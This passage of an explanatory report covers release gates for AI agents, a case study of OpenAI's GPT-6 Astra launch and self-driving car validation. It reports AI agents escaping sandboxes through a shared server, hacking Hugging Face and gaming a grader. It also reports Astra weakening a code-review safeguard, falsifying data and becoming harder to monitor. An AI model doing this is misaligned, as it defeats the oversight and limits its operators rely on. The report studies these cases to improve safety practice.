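AWS's *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* (an SME is a subject-matter expert) puts automatic checks before human review, so that approvers never review a version that has failed. It also warns that approvers without objective criteria make inconsistent decisions. The refund agent's owner therefore needs the result for each criterion, the failures and a list of what nobody tested, not just an overall score and an "approve" button.

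The approval record should include the criteria, the hashes, the test logs, the decision, the owner's name and the reasons. Red Hat, a software company that sells AI tools, recommends attaching red-team results, toxicity evaluations and scores for personal data exposure to the model before deployment. Those attachments cover the tests but not who made the decision or why.

American companies now have another reason to keep such records. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a memo of 3 December 2026 in which the US Justice Department asks prosecutors to check whether a company's records can reliably show what its AI did, and what the people around it ordered, decided and warned about. Telling a system to "follow the law" doesn't by itself show that the company's controls work. The memo creates no new legal obligations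 and doesn't require any particular record-keeping method.

However, it tells prosecutors to ask whether a company was reasonable in choosing zero data retention, under which the model's provider stores no prompts or outputs. A retailer might choose it to protect customers' privacy. The retailer would then need its own log of what the agent read and did, with restricted access and a deletion date because the log would be full of customers' private data.

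### The stages of a release

Passing the tests should get the agent only as far as the first stage of live use. Joey KL, in a post in *Joey KL's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues for gradual deployment as an extra layer of assurance, because models increasingly recognise tests and real use is more informative. The retailer's plan might look like this, with numbers chosen for illustration:

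| Stage | What the agent does | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Reads real emails and proposes refunds, but only clerks pay | 2,000 cases, with every disagreement between agent and clerk explained |
| Small share | Handles 2% of customers | 400 cases with no rule broken and no more errors than the clerks make |
| Limited permissions | Handles everyone, with a $50 limit | Three months within the loss limit |
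| Wider autonomy | Handles larger refunds, one increase at a time | New evidence before each increase |

The early stages should end after a set number of cases rather than a set time, because a quiet fortnight may contain too few cases to judge the agent. Exceeding a hard cap ends any stage immediately and sends the agent back.

In the shadow stage, the agent runs alongside the live system and sends its refunds to a dummy payment tool, which discards them. Its mistakes do no harm, so this is the best stage for finding misread receipts and odd requests that nobody thought to test. When the agent and the clerk disagree, the clerk may be the one who is wrong. The stage can't show how the agent would handle a fraudster who argues back, because fraudsters receive the clerk's reply instead of the agent's.

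The 2% share comes from the retailer's loss limit. The agent would face about two of the 100 attacks expected each month, and if both succeeded, the retailer would lose the $10,000 it can bear. At that rate, the agent would take more than six years to face 149 attacks, so the evidence about attacks has to come from the red team. A small live trial can still reveal ordinary faults quickly.

In the last two stages, the retailer can match the evidence to the permissions. If 100 attacks arrive each month and each successful one takes the maximum refund, the requirements rise like this:

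| Refund limit | Loss if every attack succeeds | Allowed attack success rate | Failed attacks needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5,000 | No limit | None |
| $200 | $20,000 | 50% | 5 |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | 10% | 29 |
| $5,000 | $500,000 | 2% | 149 |

An agent that doesn't yet qualify for the last row may still be useful in the second row. A higher limit will probably attract more fraudsters, so the retailer should recount the attacks before each increase.

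### When to test again and when to go back

AWS matches approval to the kind of change:

| Tier | Changes | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Minor prompt wording, logging settings | Automatic checks |
| Medium risk | New tool connections, restructured prompts, model settings | Automatic checks and a colleague's review |
| High risk | More autonomy, new categories of tool, a new model, changes to safeguards | Automatic checks and approval from several people, including the technical lead and business owner |

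The first row relies on someone knowing that an edit "can't materially alter agent behavior". This is hard to know in advance with a language model, so even a small rewording of the prompt should trigger the automatic attacks.

Changes outside the code need a re-test too. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that configuration, data and automation, rather than proposed code changes, triggered the worst software outages of the past year. AWS's *Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* adds changes in the business itself. If the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, the unchanged agent may keep refusing valid refunds. AWS suggests notifying an agent's owner when such a process changes, and reviewing each quarter whether the agent still fits the business. A new kind of attack, or a notice that the provider will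 withdraw the model, should also trigger a re-test.

Before launch, the retailer should set triggers for returning to the earlier version. One payment above the limit without approval is enough, since that should never happen. An agent exactly at the 2% threshold has three or more successful frauds in about a third of months, so a trigger at three would often remove an agent that deserves to stay. A trigger at five would remove that agent in about one month in 20, and would have a 98% chance of catching an agent within the first month after its rate rose to 10%. The software should restore the earlier version on the day of the fifth fraud instead of waiting for the monthly report, though it can only count frauds that somebody has noticed.

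AWS recommends rolling back automatically when quality falls below a threshold and rehearsing the rollback every quarter. Without rehearsals, a team may discover only during a real rollback that permissions are missing or that the old prompt no longer matches the tools. A rollback can't recover money or unsend an email. If the old version has the same fault, the last resort is to give the work back to the clerks, which is possible only if the retailer still employs some.

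Freezing all changes after an incident has drawbacks, even though it feels safe. QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), the summary of a talk by two Netflix employees, points out that fixes and security patches wait during a freeze, and that the backlog then arrives all at once. The talk was about ordinary software, but a freeze would delay the repair of a refund agent in the same way.

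### Amazon's maturity levels

AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, part of its Agentic AI Lens, describes five levels at which a company may be running all this:

| Level | Testing | Approval | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | One-time tests of easy cases | Informal emails or chats | Manual and untested |
| 2. Emerging | Automatic tests of the main parts, with gaps for attacks and unusual cases | At least two risk tiers | Documented for each agent |
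| 3. Defined | Tests of parts, connections, whole tasks and shadow runs | Routed by how much a change could affect | Automated and regularly exercised |
| 4. Proactive | Shadow runs for every significant release, constant sampling of live use | Experts and business owners review increases in autonomy | Triggered by live quality scores |
| 5. Optimized | The company's own evaluators, improved by feedback | Rules written as code | "Provably correct" and tested quarterly |

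This is a vendor's scheme, and it lists Amazon products as the way to reach levels 2 to 4, though another supplier's tools could do the same jobs. It is a reasonable list of habits, and its advice about shadow runs and rehearsed rollback would help most companies. But the levels describe the process and leave each company to decide how safe an agent has to be, so a retailer could reach level 5 with a threshold that lets half of all attacks succeed.

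### Gates built so that they can fail

When a gate has approved every version of an agent, the versions may all have been good, or the gate may be unable to reject a bad one. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes a way to tell which. The developer writes the tests for a new ability before building it. Each test checks a claim that a measurement could disprove, such as "zero injected instructions cause a real action", and a program returns pass or fail. Every later change must pass all the earlier tests too. The developer also builds deliberately broken versions, which the gate must reject.

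Soni applied the method to Antahkarana, open software for running agents that can change their own rules. Every action must go through one checkpoint, which issues a single-use token for that action, and the tools will not run without it. A program checked all 291 states that a simplified model of this logic can reach and found none in which an action got through without a token. It also caught all three broken versions. In one, actions could bypass the checkpoint, and the program found the shortest route to that failure, a four-step sequence.

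In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, none of 432 prompt injections caused a real action. If the attacks were independent, this rules out a success rate above about 0.7% for similar attacks. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and adaptive attackers often do much better.

The software then went through six more releases, during which the number of tests grew from 122 to 563 and the original safety rules held unchanged. In a separate run, a small model improved from 20% to 70% accuracy on unseen questions by adopting a strategy it had proposed itself. The gate rejected one proposed change that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

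The rule most worth copying is about who may change the safeguards. The system may make its own policy stricter if the change passes the tests, but only a person can approve a looser one. The system cannot edit the tests used to evaluate its proposals.

Soni acknowledges that these results are self-graded and that the proofs cover small, simplified models. The proofs also leave out the learned part that scores how risky an action is, so they show that every payment in the model goes through the checkpoint, but not that the checkpoint was right to allow it. A fraudulent $40 refund that looks ordinary could get a valid token. Soni has set limits in advance on false alarms and response times for a live deployment, so that the deployment can fail the test, but had no results to report in July 2026.

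The retailer can test its gate with broken versions of its agent without using any of the mathematics. It could remove the $50 limit from a copy of the agent, or tell the copy to obey any email that claims to come from the warehouse, and submit it to the gate under an ordinary name. If the gate approves the copy, its earlier approvals are very weak evidence that those agents were safe to release.

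### Internal use needs its own gate

Companies often try an agent on their own staff first, which is a sensible stage of a rollout but risky if it replaces the release gate. An agent for the finance department may see payroll and approve invoices, which is more access than any customer-facing agent would get, and it still reads emails from strangers. It should pass a gate suited to that access before any employee uses it.

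The same is true of the companies that train models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that internal use could already carry unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its public announcement.

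OpenAI describes an internal model that caused trouble without any attacker. It was told to post results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the task's documents said to post them on the public site GitHub, and the model followed the documents. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to stop it. Earlier models had given up, so a gate that relied on their record would have missed the problem.

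### A fixed wait before internal use

In November 2026, annawang proposed a simple gate for this stage in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would file the hash of a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) with an auditor, and for the next X calendar days could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Legislators would set X at 10 to start and perhaps raise it to 90, because some problems of more capable models take longer to appear.

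The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. Models below a minimum level of ability would be exempt, so that the rule doesn't cover harmless ones. Developers that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. All developers could continue training during the waiting period, partly because a ban on training would encourage them to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

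A waiting period is attractive because a date is much easier to check than a safety argument. But the rule still needs criteria for what the tests must show, because a developer could otherwise run weak tests for X days and then proceed.

Ten days would also be short. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen cites the EU's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) is appropriate for most serious risks.

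A related proposal by Anthropic's chief executive aims to slow AI research by law. Amodei (2026) includes a speed limit among his principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under the details Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic has promised to try 14 days itself, but only for research on improving capabilities, so staff could use the model for other work from the first day. Häggström (2026) calls this promise inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

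The delay would burden developers and slow their work less than it sounds. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continues with the previous model. Lifland estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak confirmation. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer capping the share of computing power spent on capabilities research to imposing a delay, and would ideally combine the two.

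Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that a model should be in public use for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor, because a model too untrustworthy for the public is too untrustworthy for that job. This is persuasive for models that might act against their developers, but less so for a model that behaves well but would help malicious users as readily as legitimate ones, since the developer can keep malicious users from accessing it internally.

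annawang's version leaves several questions open. If testers find a fault on day nine and the developer retrains the model, the repaired checkpoint has a new hash. A strict rule would restart the wait, which gives the developer a reason not to fix small faults. Letting "sufficiently similar" checkpoints share a wait avoids this, but somebody has to judge similarity. A filed hash also shows only that the weights existed on that date. The auditor needs access to the company's computers to learn which weights its researchers are running.

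### Who may waive a failed check

The proposal has an emergency exception that ordinary companies could copy. The auditor may release one named checkpoint early, solely to respond to a specific incident, such as a harmful model that only a newly patched one can counter. A standards body or the legislature must then confirm or revoke the decision within a set time.

Suppose the refund agent passes every attack test two days before the Christmas sales, but only 97% of its actions have complete records and the minimum is 99%. The retailer could reasonably waive the minimum for 14 days if clerks log the missing cases by hand. It shouldn't waive the $50 limit or any other hard cap, because hard caps are meant to hold even under deadline pressure.

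A waiver should name the version, the failed check, the reason, the temporary safeguard and the waiver's end date. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should sign it. When the waiver expires, the company should roll the agent back to the earlier version unless the new one has since passed the check. Someone more senior should sign any extension. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking permission.

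Companies can also grant waivers without noticing. AWS suggests that low-risk changes may go through automatically when an approver doesn't respond in time. This avoids delays, but the record should show that nobody made a decision. AWS also warns that when procedures are too heavy, teams bypass them for urgent changes and leave no record.

Internal auditors should count the waivers for each check. If three out of four releases needed a waiver for incomplete records, the real minimum is the level those releases reached, and the retailer should either fix the logging or openly defend the lower number. A prosecutor following the Justice Department's memo would also look for the waivers, since each one records that the company was warned and what it decided to do.

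## A gate in operation: the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after rating it Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The company published dates, test results and some of its doubts, so outsiders can follow the decision step by step.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | Agents under test at OpenAI reach the internet and break into Hugging Face |
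| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the break-in |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra with its strongest cyber functions restricted |

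### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in changed the rules under which OpenAI developed Astra, although Astra took no part in it. In July the company was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. To measure their full ability, it ran the test without the filters that block such work in its products. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal server, and they escaped through that server.

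OpenAI had plenty of warning. Its technical report on the incident describes agents leaving each other notes on that server in May, during training. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through it, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board and reached the internet again.

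From 10 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using login credentials they had found exposed online and previously unknown flaws. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read online that the grader also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this. Training had rewarded similar cheating before.

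METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked on every task, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. METR and Redwood Research had three people at OpenAI for a total of six days, unpaid, and OpenAI's planned repairs were outside their scope. Their investigation is good evidence of what went wrong, but it can't confirm that the repairs OpenAI relied on for Astra are effective.

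A gate before public release would not have prevented any of this, because the harm came from the tests used to gather evidence for such a gate. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products would have prevented the incident, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitor using what it learned from the investigation, which made this particular incident easier to catch. Staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. The more valuable change is probably that, when the monitoring system raises its most severe alert, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

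### What OpenAI paused

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that the company had voluntarily informed the government of the delay. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including in training and tests. It estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%.

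OpenAI also added a gate for internal use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a version of Astra has to pass "blocking alignment evaluations" and go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI makes it broadly available to staff as a coding agent. This is the right place for a gate after an incident that involved no customers, but the system card gives no pass mark for the evaluations.

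The pause in training was a separate measure and, as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* objected, covered less than the word "pause" suggests. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. It held its largest planned run until 28 August, but says the larger runs it delayed were meant for future versions of Astra. The longer hold may have made those versions safer, but not the version released to the public six days after the hold ended.

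It is also hard to tell how much of this the capability threshold caused. OpenAI dates the two-week pause to the aftermath of the break-in, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune also reports that OpenAI had never paused parts of its development over safety concerns before. Even a narrow pause gave competitors time they could use, and it is better evidence of commitment than a policy document.

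### The evidence that Astra was Critical

A model can reach the framework's Critical level in two ways. Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns one of them, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

Astra's most striking score, 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tested, is also its least relevant. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives the model a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so it doesn't test whether a model can find unknown flaws. Astra had also learned about some old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published one that it recalled from training.

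OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks, which is direct evidence of the ability the framework describes.

The expert assessments come closest to the criterion. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of widely used, hardened software and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The specialists supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to get from an ordinary account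 to full control of an operating system in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

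OpenAI could have argued against a Critical rating, because it describes successful attacks on only one hardened browser and one operating system, and the "many" in its threshold usually means more than two. It gave the rating anyway, even though this meant stricter safeguards and unwelcome publicity. A company should apply an imprecise threshold this way when the evidence is close, but the outcome depended on OpenAI's willingness to read its own wording strictly.

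### The evidence for the safeguards

Before release, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards dealt with two risks: criminals using Astra for attacks, and Astra attacking something without being asked. The main results all compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses cyber jailbreaks | 91.5% | 59% | Fixed set of prompts, model alone without the product's filters |
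| Attacks off-limits systems | 0% | 56% | Hardest ExploitGym tasks, cyber safeguards not active |
| Serious misbehaviour flags | 34 | 73 | 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI staff, with simulated tools |
| Unauthorised transactions | 4.3% | 7.4% | Deliberately tricky office tasks, with the usual rules on asking for confirmation |

The jailbreak result probably overstates the improvement. Attack programs had written the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol was to be expected. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's own score more credible. Astra refused least often in cybersecurity, the category in which it is Critical. Its refusal rates in the other four categories were between 94.7% and 98.3%.

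The product also has filters that this test left out. OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got past these defences and drew out help with writing attacks, and it then added further protections. Four outside red-teaming companies, which had more information about the safeguards than an ordinary user would, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria of both unlocking forbidden help and leaving the model able to do the work.

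OpenAI designed the test with off-limits systems after the break-in. It chose the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get the planted answer in more than half of the runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks without cheating. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this trap, though it had penalised cheating in other tasks. The result suggests that this training generalised to a new situation, but the test covers only two planted systems and one kind of task.

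For the simulation, OpenAI replayed its employees' past conversations with Codex, its coding agent, up to the last turn and let each model continue. Another language model simulated the tools. A serious flag meant behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra edited a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live so that it let unreviewed code through. The fall from 73 flags to 34 is much larger than chance would explain. Astra still got about one serious flag in every 1,600 tasks, and more flags than its predecessor for searching for login credentials. OpenAI warns that the simulation is better evidence about internal use than about customer use.

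Astra's written reasoning was also harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This especially weakens the simulation, because its monitor raised flags by judging the model's reasoning, so some of the fall from 73 to 34 could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. The test with planted answers is less affected, because an attack on a planted system leaves traces that don't depend on what the model wrote. Monitoring of customers' agents, which is meant to catch whatever the other safeguards miss, also becomes less reliable.

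OpenAI replies that good alignment is the main protection and monitoring is only a second layer. It cites the alignment tests to justify releasing a model that is harder to monitor. But some of those test results came from monitoring, so the two lines of evidence support each other less than they seem to.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built its own version of the situation behind the break-in. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. For instance, it tried to slip malicious code into open-source projects and created fake identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access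 more explicitly, it went beyond the challenge in 2 of 500 runs.

Astra took the planted answers in none of OpenAI's runs, but a related test run outside OpenAI produced a rate of 12%. OpenAI's result was valid, but it covered only one trap. In AISI's tests, stating the limits in the instructions removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, and companies that use Astra can do the same. Instructions still can't replace blocking the network. In some runs Astra asked for permission, received only an automated message and went ahead anyway.

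AISI could not determine whether Astra behaved this way because it suspected a simulation. The results are much less worrying if Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake. However, in real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before taking forbidden actions. In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

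Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

OpenAI published these findings with the release, including the unflattering ones. On 9 September, six days after the launch, it expanded the system card's account of its limitations and stated more clearly that finding no failures in a test doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. Customers who had read only the original card would have come away more confident than those who read the revised one.

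### What OpenAI restricted

OpenAI left Astra's strongest cyber functions out of the general release. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that required writing an attack to prove that a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses more requests.

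OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers' agents. If the monitor detects what looks like a serious unauthorised action, it can pause or end the conversation. It runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so the agent may do damage before the monitor reacts. On some interfaces, the monitor can raise an alert but can't stop the agent.

OpenAI warned that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* points out that the restrictions would also keep some companies and public bodies from finding their own weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks increase. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that without appropriate safeguards the same abilities could also make attackers more effective. That is a good reason to vet users. The gap between 2.4%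 and 92% suggests that OpenAI accepted many false blocks to avoid a few very harmful false passes.

### The case for release and the objections

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) sets out the company's argument in seven points. OpenAI says Astra is more capable than its predecessor but also harder to jailbreak, better at staying within its instructions, more resistant to prompt injection and more closely watched. The seven points also include the decline in monitorability, which is the strongest point against OpenAI's case. The company expects other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If they do, defenders benefit from getting Astra early, and a long delay would protect nobody.

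The main weakness of this argument is that it is mostly comparative. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the break-in and had a lower cyber rating, so behaving better than it is a modest standard. If Astra takes half as many harmful actions but each can do three times as much damage, the expected harm rises by half. OpenAI's framework requires that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk in absolute terms, and an improvement over the last model doesn't show that they do.

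Critics also doubted that OpenAI had understood the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the warnings OpenAI had missed. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, objects that OpenAI treated the problem as mostly ordinary and included almost none of the agents' own reasoning in its technical report. OpenAI did quote some of that reasoning in its shorter public account, and it named faults in both its training and its security. If the problem goes deeper than OpenAI thinks, fixing servers and adding monitors won't be enough. The AISI results give some reason to think it does, although Astra's results in other tests suggest that its training had also changed its behaviour.

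Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also revising the framework while applying it. Sixteen days later, the company released Astra under the existing version. It made sense to learn from the incident, and the new measures were stricter than the existing version required, but OpenAI was both designing the safeguards for a Critical model and judging whether they were good enough.

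### Which thresholds decided the release

OpenAI did use numerical thresholds, but not where the decision was hardest:

| Decision | Criterion | Numerical threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Yes, based on experts' scores | Above three of the four, so High |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Four prediction tests, three of them new | Yes, but preliminary | Below all four, so not Critical |
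| Cybersecurity, Critical | Attacks on "many hardened" systems | None | Critical |
| Broad internal use | Blocking alignment evaluations | None published | Allowed after a restricted period |
| Public release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | None | Released with restrictions |

The biology thresholds were only indicative, but they were still useful because readers can check that Astra scored 56% on a virology test with a threshold of 31%. Readers can't check the last row in the same way. OpenAI's leadership made the decision after a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group, based on a Safeguards Report that the public can read only in summary. Some of the secrecy is justified, since the full report contains details that attackers could use.

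The gate delayed parts of Astra's development, closed off routes out of the test environment, put every use of Astra with tools under monitoring and kept its most dangerous functions from the general public. It also moved the point of control from launch to the earlier moment when staff first use a model. OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards follows the same approach.

OpenAI did not publish what test results would have kept Astra from the public altogether. A refusal rate of 80% might have done so, or 100 serious flags in the simulation. OpenAI has also said it will not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it has not given a number for that limit. It could set one before it tests the next model.

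## Release approval for vehicles, medical devices and weapons

OpenAI released Astra without publishing a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Makers of self-driving cars have an obvious limit, the rate at which people die in crashes when humans drive, but they can't measure whether a new car meets it before release, so they have had to find other kinds of evidence. Medical device makers have a similar problem with software updates, as do armed forces with enemies who adapt.

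### Why test driving is not enough

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. The method is the same as for attacks without a success, with miles in place of attacks. If F is the chance of a death per mile, then

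n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Injuries and crashes are more common, so they take fewer miles to measure:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
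|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than with human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than with human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. To detect a 5% improvement in the death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles, which would take nearly 10,000 years.

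Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is almost the shortest of these distances for deaths. At the 2013 rate, about three people would die over that distance. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to compare deaths.

Waymo drove those miles after release, with many versions of its software, so even a perfect record over them could not have served as a release test. Each new version starts with no record. Injuries are a more practical check on a new version. Over five million miles, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 19 crashes with injuries and Waymo's cars about three, so a serious deterioration would show up soon. Deaths will probably fall along with injuries, but a car could in principle have fewer minor crashes and more fatal ones.

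### What replaces the miles

Kalra and Paddock suggested simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies, but warned that some uncertainty would remain. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to combine scenarios into an estimate of risk. For each scenario, the tester multiplies its frequency by the chance that it leads to a crash and by the harm from such a crash. The tester then adds up the results across the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is supposed to drive.

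Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of the car 50 times per million miles, the car hits the cyclist in 0.2% of those cases, and 10% of the collisions cause a serious injury. The scenario adds 50 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.01 serious injuries per million miles. Observing ten of these collisions would take 100 million miles of driving on the road, but only about 5,000 runs of the scenario in a simulator.

The total leaves out scenarios nobody thought of, and it is wrong if the simulated cyclist brakes better than real cyclists do. Developers therefore check simulations against closed tracks and public roads. They can also use past accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.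 This is good evidence of how the software handles the mistakes people make, but human crashes don't include mistakes that only software would make.

The results still need a baseline, and many developers aim for a positive risk balance, which means fewer deaths and injuries than with human drivers. The comparison has to cover the same kind of driving. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example for a system that drives only in traffic jams, with illustrative figures of 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours of human driving. If the developer used the death rate for all roads instead, the system would look safe mainly because traffic jams are slow.

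### Waymo's release criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo approves a new release. The company applies twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable test for each requirement |
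| Collision avoidance | Crashes in conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human baseline |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations likely to cause grave injury, and how often new ones turn up |
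| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring on the road, with the power to suspend the service |

Waymo's criterion for predicted collision risk uses crash rates for human drivers in general, including drunk and sleepy ones, as its baseline. The baseline for collision avoidance is harder to beat because it models a sober driver who is already looking at the danger.

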